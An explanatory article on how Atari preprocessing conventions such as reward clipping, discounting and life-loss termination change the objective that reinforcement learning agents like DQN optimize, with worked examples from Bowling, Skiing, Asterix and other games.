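# How Atari preprocessing conventions change what reinforcement learning agents optimize

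## Atari games as a test for learning agents

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but the usual preprocessing turns both into a reward of 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) found that an agent trained on these altered rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets. It averaged 2,711 points a game, while an agent trained on the real points averaged 4,964.

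Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in reward. Since 2013, researchers have commonly tested agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The agents rarely play the games in their original form. A layer of code between the game and the agent, called a wrapper, alters the images the agent receives, the actions it can take, the rewards it learns from or the point at which an episode of play ends. These alterations are called preprocessing.

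Most of the settings became standard through two DeepMind papers about an agent named the Deep Q-Network, or DQN. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) trained it on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) extended this to 49 games, training a new network for each one but keeping the design and settings the same. DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. Using one group of settings for 49 very different games is hard, and much of the preprocessing exists to make it possible.

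### The Arcade Learning Environment

Atari tests of learning agents run on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2013) presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a way to evaluate general-purpose agents. ALE is built around Stella, an emulator that reproduces the console on a modern computer, and it gives other programs access to hundreds of games. Time is measured in frames, each a single screen image lasting a sixtieth of a second. The joystick has nine positions, including the centre, and each can be used with or without the fire button pressed, which makes 18 actions. The agent receives a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, plus a reward equal to the change in the player's score. An episode starts from a reset and ends when the game does, often with the loss of the last life.

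Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, give three reasons for testing agents on Atari games: the games vary enough to demand general ability, people find them hard and interesting, and an independent party made them, so no experimenter could shape the tasks to suit a favourite method. The last reason also supports using the score to measure success, since the game's designers decided what earns points and the console counts them. The raw game score of an episode is the sum of all points from start to game over, with late points counting as much as early ones.

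The game score is an imperfect measure even before any wrapper modifies it. Machado and colleagues point out that in some games an agent can maximize its score by collecting small rewards in a loop, without ever attempting what a human player would consider the goal. They still use the score because nearly everyone reports it.

Scores in different games have wildly different scales, so papers usually convert them to a human-normalized score:

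100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

In Pong, for instance, random play averages −20.7, the human tester 14.6, and Double DQN (a later variant of DQN) 20.9, giving Double DQN a human-normalized score of 118%. The human baseline is fairly modest. The tester in the 2015 paper had about two hours of practice on each game, played without sound, and had at most five minutes per episode.

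### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modeled as Markov decision processes. The environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. "Markov" means that the probabilities of r and s′ depend only on s and a. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

In the ALE, the true state is roughly the console's 1,024 bits of memory. A screen image is only a partial observation of that state. For example, a single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Mnih and colleagues formally treat the entire history of images and actions as the state, but their network receives only the last four processed images. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers should therefore describe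 the ALE as a partially observed process, and the image processing as a set of techniques for handling partial observability.

The agent's aim is a large return, the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

DQN discounts future rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per decision step, which is each time the agent chooses an action. A choice normally covers four frames, so there are fifteen decision steps in a second of play. A reward 69 steps (4.6 seconds) away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts about a ten-thousandth as much. Van Hasselt and colleagues call agents with this setting "fairly myopic". According to Machado and colleagues, agents still generally score better when they learn with discounting than without it, although the score is not discounted at evaluation.

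The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from there, and the action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. The 2015 paper tracks DQN's value estimates through a game of Breakout, in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. The predicted value is about 17 while the agent clears the lowest bricks. It rises to about 21 when the ball is about to break through to the top, and passes 23 once the ball is bouncing above the wall. Because every brick counts as 1 after preprocessing, these values are roughly the number of bricks the agent expects to knock out, with later bricks discounted.

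### The DQN learning target

An agent that knew the best achievable action values could play perfectly by picking the highest one each time. DQN tries to learn them from a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the best value available now equals the expected sum of the immediate reward and γ times the best value available at the next step. So the agent stores its experience as transitions (s, a, r, s′), draws small random batches from the most recent million, and computes for each transition the target

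y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ possible in s′. It then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between y and its current estimate Q(s, a). The second term of the target is itself an estimate. Using it this way is bootstrapping, and it can be unstable, because every change to the network also moves the targets. The 2015 version computes the targets with an older copy of the network and refreshes that copy only now and then.

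At a terminal state the second term disappears and the target is just

y = r

When the game is over, no reward can follow, so the correct value of the future is zero. The learning algorithm can't check whether the game is over, so it relies on a flag, set by the wrapper, that comes with each transition. If a step gives no reward and the network's estimate for the value of the next state is 20, the target is 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 without the flag and 0 with it.

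### One decision through the stack

When an agent playing Ms. Pac-Man with a frame skip of four chooses "left", the wrapper sends "left" to the emulator for four frames in a row, and the agent cannot choose another action during those frames. This saves time because running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network. Mnih and colleagues note that a frame skip of k lets the agent play roughly k times as many games in about the same running time.

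The wrapper adds up the points the player scores over the four frames. If the player gets 25 for a pellet and 200 for a ghost, the total is 225.

Next the wrapper builds an image by taking the larger value of each pixel across the last two of the four frames. The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games show certain objects on even frames and others on odd ones. The glow of an old television hid this flicker from people, but an agent reading a single frame might miss some objects. The wrapper also converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.

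Reward clipping then turns any positive sum into 1 and any negative sum into −1, and leaves zero unchanged, so the 225 becomes 1. Because clipping happens after summing, the agent receives 1 for the pellet and the ghost together, rather than 2.

The network receives a stack of four images, made up of the new image and the three before it. Of the last sixteen frames of play, the stack draws on the 3rd and 4th, 7th and 8th, 11th and 12th, and 15th and 16th. The sixteen frames span about a quarter of a second, enough to show which way things are moving.

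Last, the wrapper flags whether the episode has ended. Game over always ends an episode. Under life-loss termination, losing any life also ends it, although the game continues. In Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning code, a reset after such a loss sends one do-nothing input and continues the game with the remaining lives. The wrapper restarts the game only after game over.

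| Step | Usual setting | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the action | 4 frames | Which action sequences are possible |
| Sum the rewards | Over those 4 frames | When reward arrives, not how much |
| Pool two frames | Larger value of each pixel | Observation only |
| Grey and shrink | 84 × 84 pixels | Observation only |
| Clip the reward | −1, 0 or 1 | Reward |
| Stack images | Last 4 | Observation only |
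| Flag the episode's end | Game over, often also a lost life | Episode end, and so the learning target |

The code in Stable-Baselines3 differs slightly because it checks for a lost life before clipping the reward. The order doesn't affect the result, since the check changes only the end-of-episode flag and clipping changes only the reward.

Pooling, shrinking and stacking frames can change scores considerably. Castro varied the number of stacked frames for DQN on five games and found large effects. But these steps change only what the agent can tell apart. A given sequence of joystick inputs earns the same reward with or without them, so they don't change how those sequences rank.

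### Randomness and the choice of actions

The original console had no source of randomness, and neither did the first ALE. The same inputs always led to the same game, so an agent could do well by memorizing one good sequence of inputs and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, a program that does essentially this. In the game Asterix, it averaged 6,909 points, while DQN averaged 3,501.

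Two common remedies are random no-op starts and sticky actions. For random no-op starts, the wrapper begins each episode with a random number of do-nothing inputs, up to 30 in most implementations, so that the agent takes over from varying positions. For sticky actions, the emulator has a set probability on each frame, usually 0.25, of repeating the last action it executed instead of the agent's current input.

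No-op starts are weaker than sticky actions because everything after the opening remains predictable, and in the game Freeway they have no effect at all. Sticky actions apply throughout the episode but barely hinder a player that reacts to the screen, because a new action is delayed by k frames with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75, an average of a third of a frame. When Machado and colleagues used sticky actions in Asterix, the Brute's score fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

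A reduced action set leaves out joystick inputs that duplicate others in a particular game. In Phoenix, where the ship ignores most diagonals, the reduced set has 8 actions instead of 18. Most libraries use the reduced set by default, and Castro found that choosing the full or reduced set can change DQN's results substantially.

### Training on one game, scoring on another

Both DQN papers state that rewards are clipped only during training. At evaluation, the agent's result is the game's own score, and losing a life no longer ends the episode. In the 2015 paper, each trained agent played 30 episodes of up to five minutes. Each episode began with a random number of no-op actions, and the agent acted randomly 5% of the time. The image processing and frame skip are kept at evaluation because the network was trained with them.

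The training objective is a discounted sum of clipped rewards up to the next flagged ending, while the published score is an undiscounted sum of real points over a whole game or up to the time limit. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap in 2013, writing that clipping might hurt performance because the agent cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. The discount factor gets less attention. Castro grants that scoring without discounting may be desirable, as a kind of held-out test, but wants papers to state the discount factors they use for both training and evaluation. For Atari scores, the evaluation discount factor is 1.

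Machado and colleagues propose dropping the separate evaluation phase and reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes, partly so that the reported score reflects the loss if an agent learns a good policy and then loses it. Their protocol requires two versions of each reward, a clipped one that the wrapper passes to the learner and the original points that the experimenter logs.

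## What it means for preprocessing to change the objective

An agent's published score and its training objective are both sums over an episode of play. They differ in how much each reward counts, how much delay matters and where the sum stops. For a policy π, the published score is an estimate of

score(π) = E[p₀ + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N]

With all the usual settings switched on, the agent trains to maximize

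train(π) = E[sgn(p₀) + γ sgn(p₁) + γ² sgn(p₂) + … + γᴹ sgn(p_M)]

Here pₜ is the number of points the game awards during decision step t, summed over its four frames. E is the average over many episodes, which differ because of random starts, sticky actions and the agent's random moves. The function sgn represents reward clipping, which keeps only the reward's sign. The discount factor γ is usually 0.99.

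N is the decision step on which the game ends. Published evaluations usually also have a time limit, in which case N is the step on which the game ends or the limit is reached, whichever comes first. M is the step of the first lost life, the end of the game or the frame cap, whichever comes first. The frame cap counts only if the code marks it as a true ending for the learner. After a lost life, the learner starts a new sum, so it still counts points from the next life but never credits them to actions taken before the loss.

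### Comparing policies by rank

A preprocessing step changes the objective if it can change which of two policies ranks higher. The two sums are almost never equal, but that alone doesn't change the objective.

The reward changes that pass this test are known exactly. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three operations. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential-based shaping, adds rewards that cancel out over an episode. The third moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the action's average reward the same. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and the same discount factor for both reward functions.

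A weaker requirement, that the best policy stays the best, would be enough if agents played optimally, but they are usually far from it. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports that an improved descendant of DQN had a median score about 3% of the way from random play to the human world record. Agents at that level are choosing among mediocre policies, so the order of those policies matters.

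Multiplying every reward by a positive constant scales every sum of rewards by the same factor, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Machado and colleagues describe how some early ALE agents used this to handle the different reward scales of different games. The agents divided every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward they received, on the assumption that it was typical. If it wasn't, the remaining rewards would be huge or tiny and learning could go badly, but the objective stayed the same as long as the divisor was fixed.

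Replacing each reward with its sign can change the objective, depending on the game. One reward of 100 is worth more than two rewards of 10 in the original score, but after clipping it is worth 1 and they are worth 2. In Pong, each point is already worth +1 or -1, so clipping has no effect.

Converting the screen to greyscale doesn't change the objective. Mnih and colleagues did it because full images in 128 colours took a lot of computation to process. Like the other image steps, it leaves rewards alone, but it reduces the number of policies available. If two objects have the same brightness and shape but different colours, the network can't learn to chase one and avoid the other. The agent may therefore play badly, and it may look as though it is pursuing the wrong goal, but the policies it can still follow are still ranked in the same order.

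### Potential-based shaping

Shaping means adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and it easily goes wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a row of positions, where each move earns −1 and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every move to the right to speed up learning. Each move to the right then earns 2 and each move back earns −1, so a round trip earns 1. Without discounting, going back and forth for ever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 bicycle simulation in which something very similar happened. Its designers rewarded progress towards the goal without penalizing movement away from it, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

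The repair comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each move from s to s′ add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, let the potential rise by 3 with each position. A move right gains 3 and a move left now loses 3. These cancel over a round trip, which still loses 2 overall.

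This works for any choice of Φ because the additions cancel. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves, and the discounting is arranged so that the two are equal. Over an episode that begins in s₀ and ends after n steps in sₙ, what remains is

shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

No policy can affect Φ(s₀), since the start comes before the first action. The other leftover term, the discounted potential of the final state, can change which policy is best, because the agent's actions help decide where and when the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two possible endings, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and another with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, and leaving out the starting potential they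 share, the shaped rewards are about 110 and 990, so the ending with no reward becomes the better choice. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out.

A survival bonus that adds 1 to the reward at every decision step illustrates this condition. If play never ended, the bonus would be harmless, since every policy would gain the same amount. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is equivalent to setting Φ = −100 everywhere, because 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1. But with a potential of zero at the end of an episode, the formula also requires a reward of 100 on the last step. A plain survival bonus omits that reward, so it favours long episodes over short ones. In Atari games with life-loss termination, each lost life ends an episode.

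### Training with one discount, scoring with another

Potentials that cancel at γ = 0.99 do not cancel at γ = 1. Each visit to a state adds a residue of about a hundredth of its potential, and a large enough potential can outweigh the score. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows more generally that reward functions that rank all policies identically at one discount factor can produce nearly unrelated rankings at another, even if the two factors are arbitrarily close. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, so it is little guide to how much the rankings differ in an actual Atari game, where nobody chose the rewards to produce such a difference.

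However, discounting can reorder policies even without shaping or clipping. Suppose an agent can have either one reward of 1 now or two such rewards 100 decision steps later, a wait of less than seven seconds. Waiting doubles the score. But at γ = 0.99 the two later rewards are worth only 0.73 together, so taking the single reward now is better under the training objective.

The effect is larger in long games. Suppose a player collects one reward of 1 every second. Another minute of play has a discounted value of about 7.1, and so does another hour, although the hour brings in 3,600 points and the minute only 60. The agent still has good reason to avoid dying in the next second, which would lose it nearly all of the 7.1, but it has almost no reason to give up a reward now for anything that happens a minute later.

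Machado and colleagues point out that discounting helps by discouraging agents from putting off scoring. There is also a mathematical reason to discount. According to Klassen's slides, the theory of undiscounted problems assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state, where rewards stop. In some Atari games a good agent can stay alive indefinitely, so the undiscounted sum of rewards has no limit without a time cap. Agents tend to score higher when they train with discounting, so a changed objective can be better to learn from. Failing the ranking test therefore does not prove that a change is harmful.

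Castro argues that a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor. If the same algorithm runs with two different factors, we can't tell from the theory alone which resulting policy is better. Castro therefore calls for papers to report the discount used in training, γ_train, and the one used in evaluation, γ_eval. γ_train can vary between algorithms, and it can be a set of numbers because some agents learn with several discounts at once. γ_eval must be the same for all the algorithms in a comparison.

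Papers define their algorithms on a Markov decision process and test them on the ALE, but Castro complains that they rarely state how the two correspond. Some of the settings are in the emulator and others are in the library that connects it to the agent, and together they affect every part of the formal definition. The reduced action set changes the actions, no-op starts change the distribution of starting states, clipping changes the reward, life-loss termination changes the dynamics as the agent experiences them, and frame skipping and stacking change what counts as a state. Castro wants the correspondence written down because without it, nobody knows which problem an algorithm has solved or whether its success should carry over to a different one.

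Such a list also makes the ranking test easier to apply. Unlike changes to the image, changes to the reward, the discount factor or the point where an episode ends can reorder policies. No-op starts can reorder two flawed policies that are good at different openings, but a policy that plays best from every state remains the best.

### How strict the test is

Almost any change to the reward that alters how it ranks policies makes it possible for an agent to improve on the new reward while getting worse on the original. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) studies when it is safe to train on a proxy, a stand-in for the reward the designer cares about. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the proxy's expected return can never lower the true expected return. Over the set of all randomized policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the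 true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected return is a count of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by reward. With two different sets of weights, some change in those frequencies will nearly always raise one total and lower the other. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies do exist.

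*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive to be useful. It argues that reward hacking has happened only when optimizing the proxy pushes the true reward below a set threshold. A result above that threshold doesn't count, even if it is well short of optimal. This objection seems fair for Atari, since DQN did well in more than half of its 49 games despite clipping. The ranking test can identify settings that might mislead an agent, but experiments are needed to measure how much they do so in a given game.

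### Why an agent behaves oddly

Preprocessing is only one possible cause of an agent's strange behaviour. The agent may have failed to learn, or the game's own score may reward the behaviour. Comparing the strange policy with sensible play, under both the training objective and the raw game score, helps distinguish these causes.

| Cause | Higher on the training objective | Higher on raw game score |
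|---|---|---|
| Changed objective | Odd policy | Sensible play |
| Failure to learn | Sensible play | Sensible play |
| Flawed score | Odd policy | Odd policy |

In Bank Heist, the player drives around a maze robbing banks, and bonuses reappear when the player changes level. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to exploit this. It spent the whole of training collecting the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out, and never reached a good score. They saw very similar loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

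The agent's poor score seems to rule out a flaw in the game's scoring as the cause, at least for the playing time allowed. (With unlimited time, an endless loop would eventually outscore any game that ends.) The evidence doesn't settle which of the other two rows applies. Toromanoff and colleagues call the loop a sub-optimal policy and list it separately from the damage done by reward clipping, which suggests that they see it as a failure to learn, but they don't say under which objective it is sub-optimal. After clipping, how often the agent collects bonuses matters, but their size doesn't. A loop that yields a bonus every two seconds has a discounted return of about 3.8 at γ = 0.99, counting from a bonus just collected. If robbing banks properly yields rewards less often than that, the agent was right to loop, given the objective it was trained on; if more often, it got stuck. Running a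 good human game through the same wrapper and adding up the clipped, discounted rewards would show which is the case.

A single failure can also have more than one cause. Their discussion uses Kangaroo again as an example of poor exploration, because the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next. They add that clipping may make this worse, since it would reduce a larger reward for a new level to the same size as any other.

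River Raid is easier to diagnose. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while flying over it to refuel earns none but lets the player go on for longer. Toromanoff and colleagues report that agents don't recognize fuel as useful and so die quickly, which they attribute to agents lacking the knowledge a human player brings to the game. Discounting could explain part of it. If the tank would otherwise run dry in 20 seconds, and play after that point is worth 7, refuelling is worth only about 0.35 now, compared with 1 for the shot. But with two seconds of fuel left, refuelling is worth about 5, so an agent that maximized even the altered objective would fly over any container within reach. If agents still don't refuel at that point, the cause is mostly a failure to learn.

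Machado and colleagues mention agents that maximize their score by looping on small rewards. This behaviour looks just like the Bank Heist loop but belongs in a different row of the table. If the loop really does maximize the score, removing every wrapper would not eliminate it, because the agent is doing what the game rewards. The fault lies in using the score to measure good play, since the games' designers could rely on players wanting to see the next level, while a learning agent receives only the points.

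### Whether the changes belong to the algorithm or the task

One could object that none of this changes the task, since evaluation uses the game's own score. On this view, clipping is part of the learning method, like the learning rate, and only the final score matters. In discussing frame skipping, Machado and colleagues similarly describe the time scale on which an agent operates as an algorithmic choice.

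The objection is right if the question is how well a complete system plays. We can score DQN with reward clipping without asking what it was maximizing during training. The objection is weaker for settings that stay in force during evaluation, because a time limit or sticky actions at test time change the task for every agent, whatever we call those settings.

The distinction also matters for improving the agent. More training, better exploration or a larger network may help if the agent failed to learn. But if the problem is the objective, a stronger learner behind the same wrapper will pursue the wrong ranking more effectively, and its score could fall.

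The changed objective also matters when comparing algorithms, because a gap between their scores may come from different wrappers. Toromanoff and colleagues make this complaint about life-loss termination, which they consider unfair to agents trained without information about lives. Anyone applying DQN to a new problem also has to decide whether to keep reward clipping. Clipping does no harm when all rewards are the same size, but if one outcome is a thousand times as important as another, it discards information the agent needs.

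## Reward clipping

Two slightly different rules go by the name of reward clipping. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues used the sign rule, which keeps only the sign of each reward. Later papers often describe DQN as limiting each reward p to the range from −1 to 1,

clip(p) = max(−1, min(1, p))

which leaves a reward alone if it is already inside the range. The two rules disagree only on fractions, such as 0.3. Atari scores are whole numbers, so the rules always give the same result on a game's own points.

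The sign rule and the range rule can give different results if a researcher rescales the points or adds a bonus before clipping. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *FRESH*, trained a network on a person's feedback and used it to give bonuses during play, 0.2 for a good action and 0.1 for a good state. They clipped the game's reward before adding the bonuses. If they had applied the sign rule to the total, a bonus of 0.1 on its own would have become 1, the same as any number of points. The range rule would have left it at 0.1.

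The 2015 version of DQN also clips the temporal-difference error δ, the gap between the learning target and the network's current estimate, to the range from −1 to 1. This limits how far a single transition can move the estimate but does not change the reward inside the target. If an action always earns 1,600 points, the estimate approaches 1,600 in many small steps with error clipping alone, whereas with reward clipping it approaches 1.

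Error clipping can still distort values when rewards are random. Suppose an action ends the episode and earns 1,000 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise, an average of 100. With clipped errors, the rare large reward raises the estimate no more than a reward of 2 would. The estimate settles at about 0.11, where an upward error of 1 one time in ten balances a downward error of 0.11 the other nine times. If the wrapper had clipped the reward to 1 first, every error would have been within the range and the estimate would have reached 0.1, the correct average of the clipped reward. Turning off reward clipping but keeping error clipping therefore doesn't fully restore the game's own points.

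### One learning rate for every game

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards to limit the size of the error derivatives, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for all games. In the basic form of the algorithm, each update changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α δ ∇Q(s, a)

where α is the learning rate and ∇Q is the direction that raises the estimate fastest. Multiplying all the points in a game by 1,000 eventually makes δ, and so the update, about 1,000 times as large. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) gives the highest possible scores as 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball. A learning rate that suits the first game could wreck the network in the second.

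*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul et al., 2021) reports that an agent trained on unclipped scores had an average training loss below 0.01 in a handful of games and above 10,000 in another handful. Clipping narrows this range considerably. It also limits the expected discounted return in any game to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, because the agent receives at most 1 per decision step.

Clipping makes a reward of 1 and a reward of 1,000 look identical to the agent, as Mnih and colleagues warned. Castro calls this aliasing and points out that the two rewards may come from very different situations, so the agent has only partial information about its rewards as well as about the state of the game. How much clipping harms the policy depends on how a game awards points, so *Pre-training with Non-expert Human Demonstration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) is too general in stating that clipping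 results in a suboptimal policy.

### Counting events instead of points

Consider a game that never takes points away, and leave discounting aside for now. Let K be the number of decision steps on which the player scores, and m the average number of points on those steps. Then

game score = K × m

clipped return = K

Reward clipping discards the average number of points a policy earns each time it scores. Two policies keep the same ranking after clipping if this average is equal for both, or if the policy that scores more often also earns more each time. The ranking can reverse when one policy scores more often but the other earns more each time. For example, two rewards of 10 total less than one reward of 100, but they total more once each reward is clipped to 1. Discounting gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones, whatever their size.

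K can be lower than the number of scoring events because it counts decision steps, and the wrapper sums the points within each step before clipping them. A player who shoots two enemies in one decision step receives 1. If the second enemy dies one step later, the discounted return is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, although the game score is the same. The training objective therefore slightly favours spreading out the scoring, and it counts at most 15 events per second. A gain of 10 and a loss of 20 in the same step give −1, but on consecutive steps they are clipped to 1 and −1 and almost cancel.

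Clipping can count several quick scores as one. With a frame skip of four, this probably has little effect in most games, since a player seldom scores twice in a fifteenth of a second, but the effect grows with the frame skip. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) clips its training rewards to −1, 0 or 1 and reports raw scores. Its effective frame skip is 16, because two layers of code each repeat the action four times. Its agents can therefore receive only one reward about every quarter of a second, so several hits in that time may count as one.

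### Bowling

The Atari game Bowling has ten turns, with up to two balls in each. Knocking down all ten pins with the first ball is a strike, and knocking down the rest with the second is a spare. Any other turn is called open. As in real bowling, strikes and spares earn extra points that depend on the balls that follow.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018), a paper about learning from delayed rewards, describes the game as giving points only at the end of a turn. Ten turns without a strike or spare therefore yield 10 clipped rewards, and knocking down one pin per turn is enough to get them. If points arrived after every ball, a player who knocked down one pin with each ball would collect 20 clipped rewards for a score of 20.

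A strike, in which all the pins fall at once, delays the reward further. According to Xiao and colleagues, the game awards nothing at the end of that turn. It awards the points for both turns together at the end of the next one, and clipping reduces the total to 1. So a strike followed by an open turn earns one clipped reward, while two open turns earn two.

Sources disagree about the value of a perfect game in *Bowling*. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Bowling* gives 300 points for twelve strikes, but *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Atari version allows no extra balls after the tenth turn, which makes the maximum 270. Without the extra balls, the first eight turns are worth 30 points each, the ninth 20 and the tenth 10. If the game adds each turn's points only after the player has rolled the balls that decide the bonus, as a bowling alley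 does, the agent receives eight rewards in a perfect game, the first after the third turn and the last for the final three turns together.

| Play | Game score | Clipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One pin in every turn | 10 | 10 |
| Nine pins in every turn | 90 | 10 |
| A strike in every turn | 270 | 8 |

By this count, a perfect game is worse than the weakest game that knocks down at least one pin in every turn. Discounting widens the gap. Suppose each ball takes five seconds, or 75 decision steps. At the start of a long run of open turns, the discounted value of future rewards is about 0.28. If the first turn is a strike instead, the first reward comes after three balls rather than two, and the value drops to about 0.13.

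Toromanoff and colleagues report that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. They explain that ten strikes lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent does better by knocking the pins down one at a time. The timing of the rewards suggests that the agent gains instead by leaving at least one pin standing each turn, because the game then awards the points for every turn separately and without delay. Knocking the pins down one at a time gains nothing, because the game awards the points for both balls in a turn together.

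Published scores are consistent with this. A player who never gets a strike or a spare can score at most 90. The best Double DQN result Xiao and colleagues found in the literature is 70.5, while the human expert averaged about 150.

However, an agent that has learned very little would also score below 90. *SLM Lab* (2019) lists average Bowling scores of 30.3 for DQN and 31.6 for PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Random play averaged 24.1. Agents that score so close to random play may not have learned to avoid anything. Warnell and colleagues attribute the poor results of reinforcement learning in Bowling to rare rewards, which would be a problem even without clipping.

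Xiao and colleagues clipped the game's rewards as DQN does, and their agent still averaged 187. This result doesn't clear clipping of blame, because the agent also received bonuses for actions that matched the human feedback. Five such actions earned as much as a whole turn's pins, so the bonuses could easily outweigh the clipped rewards. A cleaner test would be to train two agents that differ only in clipping and count their strikes. Toromanoff and colleagues report no such comparison, so their explanation for the agent's behavior is less well supported than their description of it.

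### Kangaroo

The evidence that clipping does harm is weaker still for Kangaroo. Toromanoff and colleagues conjectured, but did not test, that clipping helps keep their agent on the first level by hiding that reaching the next one earns a larger reward.

A rough calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the agent can earn a reward every two seconds by staying where it is. Alternatively, it can climb to the next level, earning nothing on the way, collect a bonus on arrival and then go on earning at the old rate. If the bonus is worth ten ordinary rewards, then at γ = 0.99 the climb is worthwhile as long as it takes less than ten seconds. If clipping reduces the bonus to one ordinary reward, the climb has to take less than two seconds. (The figures are invented, and a second level that paid better than the first would justify a longer climb.)

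But clipping the bonus matters only if the agent sometimes reaches the second level. Otherwise it never receives the bonus, so its training data would be the same with or without clipping, and restoring the real points would not help. One could check whether the agent finished the first level in any training episode. If it never did, the problem is entirely due to insufficient exploration.

### Large and small losses

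Clipping also penalizes large and small losses equally, which can reverse whether playing or doing nothing is better. An agent that gains 1,000 points once and loses 10 points three times raises its game score by 970. After clipping, its total reward is 1 − 3 = −2, so standing still would have been better.

In Skiing, an extreme case, the player has to get down a slope quickly and pass through as many gates as possible. Schaul and colleagues describe large negative rewards at every step, and according to Xiao and colleagues, the reward for the gates arrives only at the end. After clipping, each decision step gives a reward of -1, and the penalty for missed gates is at most 1, however many the skier missed. Missing every gate is therefore no worse than finishing one decision step, or a fifteenth of a second, later. Discounting doesn't change this, because the extra step and the penalty both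 come at the end of the run and shrink by the same factor. The best policy is then to ski down as fast as possible and ignore the gates. Schaul and colleagues name Skiing and Bowling as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

In Asterix, clipping helps because it ignores the size of a loss. The score counter has six digits and resets to zero when the player reaches a million. Since the unclipped reward is the change in score, the agent receives −1,000,000 at the reset. Schaul and colleagues point out that the ideal policy on raw points is to stop scoring just before then. With clipping, the reset gives a reward of −1, which the agent recovers the next time it scores, so it has good reason to keep playing.

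Toromanoff and colleagues ran into this with their first agent. Its Asterix scores rose to a million and then seemed to collapse to random values, although the agent was playing almost perfectly and repeatedly passing the limit. They found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender. None of the 61 games they tested has a genuine reward below −1,000, so they recommend ignoring any reward below that. In these three games, the clipped reward is a better guide to good play than the reported score.

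### When frequent scoring means high scores

The best defence of clipping is that agents that score more often usually score more points. Schaul and colleagues object to clipping in principle, but they write that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, "happens to be well-aligned with the design of many Atari games".

The formula K × m helps explain this. A beginner who soon loses every life may score 20 times in a game, and an expert 2,000 times. The average size of their rewards probably differs far less, so counting rewards ranks the two players correctly. In Breakout, a brick is worth 1, 4 or 7 points depending on its row, but a full wall always has 108 bricks worth a total of 432 points. An agent that clears the wall therefore gets both the most rewards and the most points from it. The higher rows are worth more, and the ball can also knock out bricks fastest there once it has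 broken through.

The same reasoning suggests that clipping does more harm as agents improve. If two agents both survive for the full time allowed and score constantly, their values of K may be nearly equal, and m could decide which is better. Schaul and colleagues mention that clipping can cap performance in some games, which is consistent with this.

Some experimental evidence also favours clipping. One experiment compared it with three other ways of handling the different scales of reward, using a descendant of DQN trained on 57 games for a billion frames each. Clipping produced the highest mean human-normalized score. The agent didn't clip its errors, so error clipping doesn't complicate the comparison. But the experiment included only one run per game, and a few games with enormous scores can dominate a mean, so the result doesn't show that clipping is better in a typical game.

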